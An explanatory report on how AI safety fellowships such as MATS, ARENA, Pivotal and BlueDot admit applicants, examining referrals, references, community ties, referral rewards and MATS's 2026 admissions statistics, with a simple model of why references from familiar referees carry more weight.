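# Referrals, References and Community Ties in Admission to AI Safety Programs

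## How programs choose applicants and where personal ties enter

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people enter it through AI safety programs, which are fellowships, courses and mentored placements lasting from a few weeks to several months. Some teach a fixed curriculum. ARENA, for example, runs a five-week course in London on the machine-learning skills that safety researchers use. Others match each participant with an established researcher for a project. One of these, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), is based mainly in Berkeley, California, and planned its summer 2026 cohort for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has hired over 35% of the past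 fellows of its own program for full-time safety work. These figures may overstate how much a program helps a career, because programs tend to pick people who were already heading into the field.

Places in AI safety programs are scarce. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 course lists 571 applications and gives the number of people chosen as 30 in one passage and 35 in another, a rate of 5% or 6%. Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and puts the rate for similar programs at 1–5%. Online, unpaid programs can be easier to enter. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, written by an applicant (yeedrag, 2025), puts the rate at about 18% for the autumn 2025 round of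 SPAR, a part-time research program. Most people finish the first MATS form in an hour or two, and forms this short draw long-shot applications.

Many of these programs have ties to two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members came to see AI as one of the gravest risks of the century. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making where much early writing on AI risk appeared. MATS began as a joint project with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Its early money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder associated with EA, which first recommended $195,000 and then about $1 million for the second cohort. Part of the purpose, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk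 Initiative SERI MATS Program*, was to connect scholars with Berkeley's alignment researchers. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1.2 million, under a heading about growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has more recently described it as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". Introducing newcomers to a community was therefore part of the program's purpose from early on, which complicates any complaint that community ties matter in these programs but doesn't settle whether people should need such ties to get in.

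### Four kinds of tie

Talk of "connections" in admissions runs together several things that give selectors different information.

A *referral* is a third party's suggestion, made before or outside the application, that a program consider someone. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. CAIRF, another fellowship, also offers a referral reward, which goes to the first person to refer a candidate. Its staff and mentors cannot claim the reward, and no one can claim it for a candidate who has already applied. A referral may contain no judgment of the candidate's work. Its main effect can be to prompt an application from someone who otherwise would not have applied.

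A *reference* is an assessment by a referee whom the applicant has named. According to yeedrag, MATS requires two, as does Astra, a Berkeley fellowship that reuses the ones MATS has collected; ERA, in Cambridge, requests two only after an applicant passes the first round; and SPAR and the London program LASR ask for none. Because applicants choose their own referees, most references come from people who wish them well. Selectors sometimes work around this by seeking an *informal reference*, an assessment from someone the applicant did not name, such as a former supervisor whom a mentor knows. The applicant may never learn of it, in which case they cannot respond to it.

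*Prior contact* means that the applicant has met or worked with the program's organizers or mentors before applying. No one has to vouch for the applicant, because the selector already has an impression of them. That impression may come from six months of joint research or from one pleasant dinner, and the research is much better evidence.

*Community membership* means belonging to the EA or rationalist community. It is easy to confuse with mission alignment, which is how far an applicant understands and shares a program's purpose. MATS tells prospective applicants that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment" along with credible references and a record of relevant work. An applicant can have either trait without the other. A security engineer, for example, may share a program's purpose without ever having been to an EA meeting. But the evidence for the two overlaps. According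 to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, applicants for summer 2026 ranked a list of AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by its closeness to a reference ordering. Applicants also listed the AI safety courses, programs and organizations they had been involved with. The ranking is closer to a test of understanding, while the list of involvements partly records whom the applicant has already met.

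One person can supply several of these ties. A researcher who supervised a student last summer might refer her to a program, write her reference, and then be one of the mentors who rank her. A program that treats these as separate support will count the researcher's opinion three times.

Applicants do not necessarily need insiders behind them. The two referees whom yeedrag named were a manager at an insurance company and a professor from an undergraduate research project outside AI safety, and yeedrag still received offers from Astra and ERA. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project. Two mentors who had held interviews then wrote to ask what had happened, there turned out to have been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place. The contact with these mentors arose during the application itself, but an applicant without interested mentors would not have had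 the mistake corrected.

### One application to MATS

MATS took applications for summer 2026 until January 18 and announced decisions between mid-March and early April. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a centralized review. Before that, each *stream* (a mentor or mentor team with its own research agenda) reviewed its own applicants, with some central scoring added in the immediately preceding cohort.

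| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all who applied | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Engaged by at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Personal ties can matter before someone applies, when somebody mentions the program or tells a particular person to apply. The applicant then describes her background and motivation and picks one or more broad research tracks. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, screened these forms and removed about one in ten. Knowing someone can't directly affect this stage, but it can help indirectly, for instance if a past fellow reads a draft. Familiarity with the process may help too. About a quarter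 of the applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of them, against 6.2% of first-timers. However, people who came close last time are also more likely to reapply, so practice may not be the reason.

Next came the *composite score*, which decided who reached the mentors. In the empirical track, by far the largest, a language model graded each applicant's materials against rubrics, and MATS combined the grades:

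composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted sum of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams she had chosen, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. On the composite's scale of 0 to 4, top marks for research would add 2.0 points for an applicant with directly relevant experience and 1.2 for one with distant experience. People who knew the applicant had no say in these scores, but personal ties can still affect them, because a safety project that an applicant first got through a friend counts toward her score.

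MATS also collected up to two references per applicant around this time. The references were not used to calculate the score, according to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, and mentors saw them afterwards.

MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other ways applicants reached mentors. Fourteen people advanced by placing in the top 10% on a coding test, and another 133 advanced on a language model's advice about which streams would suit them. The third pathway was for trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own selection alongside the main one. Of the 23 trainees of his in the general pool, 14 had missed the ordinary cut. This pathway builds prior contact into the rules by letting a mentor who has watched people work for weeks choose them whatever their score.

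The total number of applicants who reached mentors is uncertain. MATS writes that roughly the top 600 by composite score advanced, but its table of stages lists 804. The special routes could account for some of the gap, but they do not explain why the analysis gives 638 empirical-track applicants at this stage in one place and 791 in another.

Applicants then applied to particular streams. Some mentors shared an application. The largest such group was the "megastream", in which one form went to researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Mentors read the forms and references, set work tests, held interviews and ranked applicants. Every kind of personal tie can influence these decisions. A mentor may recognize the applicant's name, trust a reference because a colleague wrote it, or message someone who once shared an office with her. The composite cut removed 1,187 people,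 compared with 615 removed by mentors, but personal knowledge could affect only the mentors' decisions. By using a central score for so much of the cutting, MATS probably reduced the influence of personal ties compared with the years when streams read everything themselves.

MATS has since changed its application again. The winter 2027 round closed on September 6, 2026, and the next opens on December 17. Applicants in the winter round took a 20-minute reasoning test and gave contact details for two referees on the first form. MATS contacts referees later, and only for selected candidates. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, referees fill in a form with set questions instead of writing a letter, which should make their answers easier to compare. Empirical-track applicants also take one or two standardized assessments before they choose streams. Mentors still rank the people they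 want, and a matching process combines their rankings with applicants' preferences to produce a single offer. MATS has therefore expanded its central testing, but the final choice still depends on mentors who may know the applicant.

### Reading the MATS data

Most of these figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated May 10, 2026, on a public website separate from the program's own. It is the most detailed public record of admissions to an AI safety program. The analyses are unsigned but very likely come from inside MATS, because the data include applications from five cohorts and mentors' evaluations of fellows from the first four. The recommendations concern the design of the autumn 2026 round. MATS does not appear to have announced the analyses or commented on them, so they are best treated as a publicly accessible working document.

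The main outcome in MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort) is whether an applicant was *ranked*, meaning that at least one stream put her on its list of people it would take. The paper uses ranking rather than offers because the size of the cohort limits offers, while mentors can rank as many people as they like. The 189 ranked applicants were the same people as the 126 who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list.

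The analysis uses a statistic called *AUC* to show how well a measure predicts which applicants are ranked. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher value on the measure than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite score predicts mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical-track applicants and 0.68 among the 791 who reached mentors. Most of the difference is circular, because applicants with low scores seldom reached a mentor who could rank them. The 0.68 is the better guide to what mentors thought, and it leaves much of their choice unexplained. Personal ties may explain some of the rest, as may interviews, work tests, mentors' particular interests and noise.

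For a yes-or-no trait, such as having a referee from an AI safety organization, an AUC near 0.5 can still mean a large advantage for the few applicants who have it. The AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of ranked applicants with the trait and the share of unranked applicants with it. If 20% of ranked applicants and 10% of unranked applicants had a connection, the AUC would be only 0.55, although the connection was twice as common among ranked applicants.

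MATS warns against relying on results from single cohorts and small groups, including those on Nanda's trainees. It ran 31 analyses without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a few patterns will have turned up by chance, and it uses repetition across cohorts to rule them out. The commentary is also less reliable than the tables. According to the text of MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree grew, but the table beside it shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

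A more serious limit is that the rankings show only whom mentors wanted. The analysis has no data on how those people performed in summer 2026 because the program had not yet started. If applicants with a certain tie ranked higher, mentors may have known something useful about them or may simply have favored them, and the rankings can't distinguish between the two. Evaluations from earlier cohorts help somewhat, but mentors wrote them about fellows they had mostly chosen themselves.

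## Who hears about a program and who is asked to apply

Rankings and scores cover only the people who applied. An engineer who has never heard of MATS can't be selected and doesn't appear in its data, even as a rejection. MATS argues that the pool of applicants limits the quality of its cohorts more than the scoring rubric does. Its evidence is that mentors' ratings of fellows averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four successive cohorts, even though the last of these moved partly to central review. But the ratings also stayed steady while the number of applicants varied between 878 and 1,454, and mentors may simply grade each group against their usual expectations.

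### How applicants hear

In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety Slack workspaces, on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and on two job boards. One board was run by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in EA, and the other by an introductory AI safety course. MATS chose these channels to reach applicants who already cared about catastrophic risk, because critics feared that such programs would teach machine-learning skills to people who would then make AI more powerful.

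MATS also asked people who filled in its summer 2023 interest form how they had heard of the program. From the 381 answers it concluded that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities". But the respondents were people interested in the program, not the group mentors later chose. In the same year MATS tried advertising more widely, with a Twitter post and a mention on the channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It expected these sources to bring weaker applicants on average, but had not yet seen a large influx from them. It was relying on the wider AI safety community to tell experienced researchers about the program, and doubted that the community was doing so.

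ARENA followed a similar policy more recently, advertising its September 2025 course in "relatively narrow channels", including the 80,000 Hours job board, Slack and its own mailing list, to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. About 280 people applied and ARENA chose 31, from countries including Kenya, Argentina and South Korea. Online channels can therefore reach a narrow social group spread across many countries. ARENA also favors applicants who show engagement with AI safety. The drawback of this approach is that a capable programmer who would have become interested after seeing the advertisement never sees it, and so doesn't apply.

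Neither program's account shows whether people who heard through a contact did better in admissions. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* (2026) collects nine analyses of the summer 2026 round, but none covers how applicants heard about the program. The most useful figures are older and come from BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that about 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants came through a recommendation. These figures imply that recommended applicants were about 1.4 times as likely to be accepted as other applicants.

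However, Jones counted more than personal referrals as recommendations. Of the 60%, 20 percentage points came from "the EA community broadly", 20 from generic referrals and 15 from 80,000 Hours, whose website counted along with its career advisers. The remaining 5 came from a group that included MATS and two makers of online videos. Watching a video or reading a web page doesn't require a personal tie. If only the first two categories involved people who knew each other, the personal share would be closer to 40%. Even that is a guess, because an EA recommendation could have come from a friend, a conference or a forum post.

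The differences between individual sources were much larger. Jones didn't report how many people the percentages were based on, and left out some percentages for some sources.

| Where applicants heard | Accepted | Produced a high-quality project | Highly engaged | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | – | – |
| Rational Animations (YouTube channel) | 15% | some | 45% | 9% |
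| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| All participants | – | 12–14% | 30% | 17% |

BlueDot's assessors did not consider the source unless an applicant happened to mention it in a main answer, so the gap between 63% and 14% must come mostly from differences in the applicants and their answers. Jones suspected that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and to have thought about their "path to impact", meaning how their work would reduce the risk. This reflects both real preparation and knowledge of what assessors look for.

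Knowing how to answer the application questions seems to matter. Of the participants BlueDot later counted as strong, 20% had applications rated only "neutral", and Jones thought the main problem was that they described their path to impact vaguely. The top rating was also a weak predictor of performance on the course. 14% of participants with that rating produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. BlueDot has since changed the form and, for another of its courses, published guidance on answering the question about impact. Applicants with friends in the field could have gotten that guidance from them.

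The LessWrong project rate is harder to dismiss, since it's about twice the average. Jones suggested that the forum attracts people who are used to doing small research projects and writing them up. If so, coming from LessWrong would indicate a skill the application form missed, though the 30% might be only a handful of people, since the total is unstated. Other sources did well on other measures. Rational Animations sent many applicants whom BlueDot turned down, but those it accepted were more engaged than average and less likely to leave. People who found the course on their own through a web search made up 8% of applications and 8% of accepted participants, and only 7% of them dropped out, the lowest rate of any group.

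### Groups and courses that lead to other programs

People also hear about programs through earlier involvement in the field. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs the research program SPAR, also supports university AI safety groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship. A student in one of these groups probably has a better chance of hearing about SPAR than an equally able student at a university without one. Taking part in a group can also help someone qualify for a program. In 2026, ML4Good, which runs short bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looked for applicants who had taken a first step into AI safety, such as taking a BlueDot course or attending events with a local university group.

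A course can be as valuable for the people it introduces you to as for what it teaches. According to BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* (2026), the course materials are free online, and people apply for access to a community of more than 8,000 who are serious about contributing to AI safety. BlueDot rejects more than half of applications. Someone who reads the same materials alone may learn just as much but miss the messages in which members share openings.

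Programs can open some of this access to more people with little effort. Before its May 2026 deadline, Pivotal held an online session with BlueDot on what strong fellowship applicants look like, advertised as Pivotal Research's *Inside Pivotal*. Anyone could register and ask one of Pivotal's directors questions without already knowing the director, though they still had to hear about the session first.

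Sometimes an organizer asks people to suggest candidates instead of advertising. Jones wrote that BlueDot occasionally had people or organizations point out candidates they thought were particularly good, took this into account when judging the application, and wanted to do it more consistently. When selectors know who suggested an applicant, the suggestion can affect whether the applicant is admitted as well as whether they apply.

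### Paying for recommendations

A few programs pay for referrals. In 2024 Impact Academy, which placed scientists and engineers from around the world with AI safety organizations, offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a candidate it selected for placement. It had a separate referral form and was also recruiting "Talent Identification Advisors". Pivotal Research offered a $1,000 referral reward for its summer 2026 cohort. Referred candidates still take the usual tests. At Pivotal, shortlisted candidates had a short video interview, a work task set by the mentor and a personal interview.

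The reward gives people a reason to think of strong candidates, which is presumably its purpose. At Pivotal's 3% acceptance rate, recommending a typical applicant earns about $30 on average, compared with $200 for someone with a one-in-five chance.

Pivotal's referral reward gives readers no particular reason to think of candidates whom Pivotal would otherwise miss. Suppose a reader knows someone with a 15% chance of getting in who already plans to apply, and a physicist with a 5% chance who has never heard of Pivotal. Recommending the first is worth $150 to the reader on average and recommending the second $50, but only the second recommendation adds anyone to the applicant pool. CAIRF's rule against rewarding referrals of people who have already applied removes the clearest cases of this, but it still allows rewards for referring people who were about to apply anyway.

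Pivotal and Impact Academy both announced their rewards on the EA Forum, so the people most likely to see them already had some connection to the community. The rewards could still reach outsiders, since a forum reader may have plenty of colleagues who have never opened the site, and $1,000 could be enough to make her write to one of them. But a reward announced there mostly pays insiders to search their own acquaintances, many of whom will also be insiders.

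The terms of such a payment can change whom people recommend. The economists Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder tested this in *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012). They paid people in Kolkata, India, to do a demanding mental task, then invited each of them to send a friend or relative to do the same work on another day. They randomly offered some participants a flat fee for sending anyone, and others a fee that was larger if their recruit performed well.

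Participants whose pay depended on their recruit's performance sent fewer relatives and more coworkers than those paid a flat fee, who lost no money by doing a cousin a favor. Participants who had done well at the task themselves sent more capable recruits when their pay depended on it, but those who had done badly did not. So people may know which of their friends are good at something and still recommend someone else, and some people don't know in the first place.

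Pivotal's reward is closer to the performance terms than to the flat fee, because a weak candidate will probably earn the recommender nothing. But in Kolkata each participant sent one person, who then got the work, so choosing a cousin meant passing over a colleague. Pivotal announced no such limit, so a reader can recommend both. The Kolkata bonus also depended on how well the recruit did the job, whereas Pivotal pays on admission, before the fellow has done any research. A recommender who wants the money therefore has reason to name people the selectors will like. If the selectors are good judges, these will mostly be people who would do good research, but if they lean toward applicants who sound familiar, the reward will bring them more of those.

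### Recruiting outside the usual circles

Programs that advertise to strangers have had mixed results, and some of the poor results came from the advertising itself. According to Jones, BlueDot's LinkedIn campaign for the March 2024 course produced no strong participants, but the numbers were small and the tracking was poor. After changes for the next round, early figures suggested that the campaign achieved at least ten times as much per dollar. The first result is weak evidence about whether good applicants can be found on LinkedIn.

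Asking an organization to share an announcement takes little effort, but it may bring in no applicants. *Cost effectiveness of outreach channels that brought 100* gives an example from outside AI safety. The organizers of an introductory EA fellowship contacted eight organizations, two of which shared it on their internal channels, and nobody applied as a result.

In May 2026, a former Google employee who organizes EA activities in San Francisco made a more personal attempt, posting an appeal on LinkedIn to technology workers who had lost their jobs. BlueDot gave a small grant to run it as an advertisement for 12 days. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* (2026) reports that the appeal was shown about 118,000 times and that the linked guide to AI safety careers got 2,200 views. Twenty-seven people booked calls in the first 24 hours, and another 13 filled in a form after the organizer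 took the booking calendar down.

Many callers needed an introduction to the whole subject, though the organizer had expected people who had already read about the risks and wanted to know where to apply. Some had worked in "trust and safety", the part of a technology company that deals with abusive users and harmful content, and assumed that AI safety was the same work applied to chatbots. Lists of resources and job boards did not help much, because newcomers who had heard of the field still couldn't tell which of the many options suited them.

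About 11 of the 27 calls had taken place when the organizer wrote up the results, and five people seemed worth staying in touch with. Of the two most promising, one had already read or watched something about AI safety, and the other had already applied for jobs through 80,000 Hours. By July the organizer could trace to the appeal at least five BlueDot applications and one admission, that of a mid-career program lead to the Frontier Security Residency in Las Vegas. An operations candidate had reached the late interviews for a job, and an unknown number of other people had applied elsewhere. These are modest results for 118,000 impressions, but the project was one person's side effort, and a few good hires would easily justify it. There is no way to tell how many of these people would have entered the field without it.

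Much of the help the organizer then gave was putting callers in touch with people. By July the organizer had made five personal introductions, including one to an experienced AI safety researcher. A local EA organizer joined the conversation with a caller in New York, who was soon going to events there. Another caller lived in Boston, where the organizer didn't know whom to ask.

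## What references add to an application

A newcomer applying to a program may need references, and the people she can ask are often strangers to those who will read her application. Suppose a mentor gets equally warm references for two applicants, one from a colleague and one from a professor the mentor has never heard of. Most mentors would give more weight to the colleague's. They would have reason to do so even if they didn't want to favor anyone, though it can look like favoritism.

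### Why praise from a familiar referee counts for more

Garg, Li and Monachou (2020) model college admissions in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. They point out that colleges often know more about applicants from privileged backgrounds, partly because the colleges know the people who write the letters. The model treats each part of an application as a signal, equal to the applicant's true quality plus a random error. The variance of that error is the signal's noise.

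Let true quality have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 among applicants, so that only about 2% of them are above 2. A selector who has read nothing should guess 0. Each signal then pulls the guess toward itself, with a weight of 1 divided by its noise:

estimate = sum of (signal × weight) ÷ (1 + sum of weights)

The 1 is the weight of the initial guess. An application that scores 1 with a noise of 2 has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.33. A reference that also rates the applicant at 1 raises the estimate by an amount that depends on the referee. If the selector knows the referee well and the noise is 0.5, the reference has a weight of 2 and the estimate rises to 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.71. If the referee is unfamiliar and the noise is 4, the reference has a weight of 0.25 and the estimate rises only to 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 0.43. The estimates differ even though both referees gave the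 same praise and the selector assessed both honestly.

| Referee | Estimate before the reference | After strong praise (1) | After a lukewarm reference (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (noise 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Unfamiliar (noise 4) | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

An unfamiliar referee may be an excellent judge of people, but the selector doesn't know how that referee uses words, which adds noise. "Outstanding" could mean the best student in ten years or the best this term. The last column of the table also shows that a lukewarm reference from someone the selector trusts does more damage than the same reference from a stranger.

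In a selective program, these effects don't cancel out, and insiders have better chances than outsiders. The selector's estimates stay closer to the average when the evidence is less reliable, so fewer of them clear a high bar. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally good, the first with familiar referees and the second with unfamiliar ones, and the selector admits anyone whose estimate is above 1.5. The selector will admit 3.8% of the first group and 1.1% of the second. If the bar is 2, the first group's chances are about eight times as high. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites an earlier result that candidates with noisier evidence are underrepresented whenever selectors take fewer than half of those who apply, as all the programs described so far do.

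Having an unfamiliar referee hurts the strongest outsiders most. With the bar at 1.5, an applicant whose true quality is 2 has a 44% chance of admission with a familiar referee and a 10% chance with an unfamiliar one. For an applicant of quality 0.5, the chance is about half a percent with either referee. The program also loses people it would have wanted. Garg and colleagues show that the outsiders who do get in are somewhat less able on average than the insiders (1.72 and 1.84 in this example), even though the two groups of applicants were equally able to begin with.

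This assumes that the selector knows how reliable each referee is, but people may overrate their friends' judgment. If the familiar referee's noise were really 2 instead of 0.5, the estimate after strong praise should be 0.50, and a selector who arrived at 0.71 would give the applicant an advantage the evidence didn't justify. The selector might still sincerely believe that no favor was involved. Studies of hiring and grant review have tested whether trust in familiar referees is warranted.

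The model also assumes that the errors in different signals are unrelated. Two independent references from familiar referees, both at 1, would lift the estimate to 0.82. But if the referees work in the same office and formed their opinion of the applicant together, the second reference adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 0.71. This must happen fairly often in a field as small as AI safety.

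### References in AI safety hiring

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety about the people they needed. He concluded that the "dominant hiring signal" was direct experience of working with a candidate, backed by a calibrated reference, meaning one from a person whose standards the reader knows. Interviewees thought having worked with someone, or hearing strong praise from a trusted colleague, was much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

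They attributed this to a shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before supervision gets worse, so a bad hire takes up time the organization can't replace. Organizations respond by hiring only people they feel sure about. In the model, this is the same as raising the hiring threshold, which also makes a reference from someone they know so valuable.

Academic praise counted for little. Teichman quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". In the model, if a professor overrates every student by the same amount, a reader who knows this can subtract the excess, and the letter is as useful as an unbiased one. But if the professor writes the same letter for everyone, the reader learns nothing about the student from it. A reader who has seen only one letter from that professor can't tell which is happening, but a former colleague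 of the professor might.

The interviews are good evidence of how people in the field think, but weaker evidence that they are right. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Interviewees described how they hire, and nobody checked whether the candidates with calibrated references turned out better. They were also mostly talking about jobs, where a mistake can last for years, whereas a fellowship lasts three months. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since fellowships are one of the main places where a newcomer can earn such a reference. Even so, some interviewees doubted the value of a fellowship reference, saying that three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

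Teichman suggested that mentors fill in a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste and speed. In the model, standard questions like these reduce the noise for readers who don't know the referee. But a mentor can evaluate only people who have already been admitted to a program, so the value employers put on these references makes the references used in admissions matter more.

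### Referees and ranking in the summer 2026 round

MATS used a language model to sort referees in the summer 2026 round into eight types by where they worked, and compared how often streams ranked applicants with and without each type. The largest difference was for *safety referees*, who work at AI safety organizations. Streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a safety referee (49 of 250), compared with 7.2% of other applicants.

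This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of the applicants without a safety referee had no referee on record. Streams ranked only 3 of the 412 applicants with no references, compared with 27 of 410 with one (6.6%) and 159 of 1,381 with two (11.5%). MATS collected references only after the first screen, so a missing reference often means that the applicant had already been screened out. The first screen removed only 212 people, so it can't account for all 412, but some of the others may have abandoned their applications. The last column of the table uses MATS's counts to give a fairer comparison, which leaves out everyone without a reference.

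| Where the referee works | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked | Share of all other applicants ranked | Share ranked among others with at least one reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 49 | 19.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 18 | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Unknown | 76 | 9 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Academia: AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% | 7.1% | 9.7% |
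| Academia: social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| AI industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Academia: other science and engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% | 9.2% | 11.6% |

An applicant with two referees can appear in two rows. In the corrected comparison, applicants with a safety referee are slightly more than twice as likely to be ranked, instead of almost three times as likely. Most of the other differences nearly disappear. A machine-learning professor seems to add about four percentage points in MATS's own comparison and less than two in the corrected one. The only other large gap is for referees outside AI and academia, such as the insurance manager yeedrag named. MATS turned yeedrag down after one work test, but Astra made yeedrag an offer with the same references.

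In MATS's table, applicants with government or AI-industry referees did slightly better than the rest, and only those with referees from other industries did worse. MATS's commentary is therefore partly wrong when it says that government, policy and industry referees "skew negative" and suggests that they may indicate less focus on AI safety. Someone who read only the commentary might advise an applicant to leave a government supervisor off the form, which the data don't support.

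A safety referee is also far from necessary, though an applicant who knows nobody at a safety organization is at a disadvantage. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 (about three-quarters) had no safety referee. Applicants with one succeeded more often (19.6%, compared with 7.2% of those without), but there were far fewer of them.

Some of the remaining gap must come from differences in the applicants themselves. The composite cut ignored letters, so they can't have helped anyone past it, but people with safety referees have usually done some of the relevant work that raised applicants' scores. Restricting the comparison to applicants who had already reached mentors removes part of this problem. Among the 791 in the empirical track, having a safety referee predicted being ranked with an AUC of 0.568, so the share with a safety referee was about 14 percentage points higher among ranked applicants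 than among unranked ones, compared with a gap of 16 points in the whole pool. The association is therefore almost as strong among applicants who reached mentors as in the whole pool, and mentors valued either the reference or something that goes with it.

MATS also built a statistical model from all eight referee types and the number of references, which reached an AUC of 0.629 among the same 791 people. MATS reports that, for this group, the composite score alone reached 0.678 and the AI-risk ranking exercise 0.612. The margins of error overlap, so the order is uncertain. A model with nine inputs also tends to fit the applicants it was built on better than new ones, and MATS reports no test on new applicants. MATS presents these results under a heading about what references add "beyond other features", but the model uses only reference data, so it doesn't show whether a safety referee helps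 an applicant whose composite score is the same as a rival's.

MATS sorted references by the referee's employer and did not grade the text, so the data also don't show what the referees wrote. Three explanations fit the results equally well. Safety referees may have written more informative references, as the interviews would suggest. Mentors may have trusted a familiar name more than it deserved. Or the applicants may have been better prepared and met their referees through the work that prepared them. MATS leans toward the last explanation, calling a safety referee the "cheapest possible" indicator of whether someone is in the field. There is a small reason to doubt that this explains everything. The number of kinds of AI safety involvement that an applicant listed had an AUC of only 0.518 in the same group, so being in the field in that loose sense made almost no difference. Working closely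 enough with someone at a safety organization to name them as a referee seems to indicate more than that.

MATS recommends showing mentors more prominently which applicants have a safety referee, based on these results. But the results describe choices mentors have already made. Mentors could already read the references, so a label next to the applicant's name would only repeat information in them. If the label influenced mentors, the association would be even stronger in the next analysis, whether or not having a safety referee predicts good research.

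### How fellows with safety referees performed

Evidence on performance comes from the preceding cohort, the only one for which MATS has data on both referee types and mentor ratings. Mentors gave the 32 fellows with a safety referee an average of 7.65 out of 10 and the other 54 an average of 7.31, according to MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*

The gap of a third of a point is small for groups this size. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of ratings in that cohort ran from 6.75 to 8.25. With that much variation, the margin of error is roughly half a point in either direction, so the real difference could be as high as 0.8 or could slightly favor fellows without a safety referee.

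The same table shows a larger difference that MATS doesn't discuss. The 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, and the 46 without averaged 7.67. This would fit the employers' complaint about professors if mentors had taken academic praise at face value and been disappointed. But the nine fellows with referees from other sciences had the highest average of all, 7.90, and nobody has suggested that scientists in other fields write unusually reliable references. With seven types of referee to compare, at least one sizable gap could easily arise by chance, which is also a reason to be cautious about the result for safety referees.

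MATS then asked whether knowing if a fellow had a safety referee would improve predictions that already used its central review scores. Reviewers had scored that cohort's applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, these four scores accounted for 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The figure stayed at 18.3% when MATS added whether the fellow had a safety referee.

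MATS concludes that reviewers had already picked up whatever a safety referee would have told them. That is plausible, particularly since one of the scores was for motivation. But the analysis covered only 59 people, so it could have missed a contribution of about six percentage points, a third of the four scores' combined contribution. Application data predict ratings poorly in any case. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the data available at application accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts.

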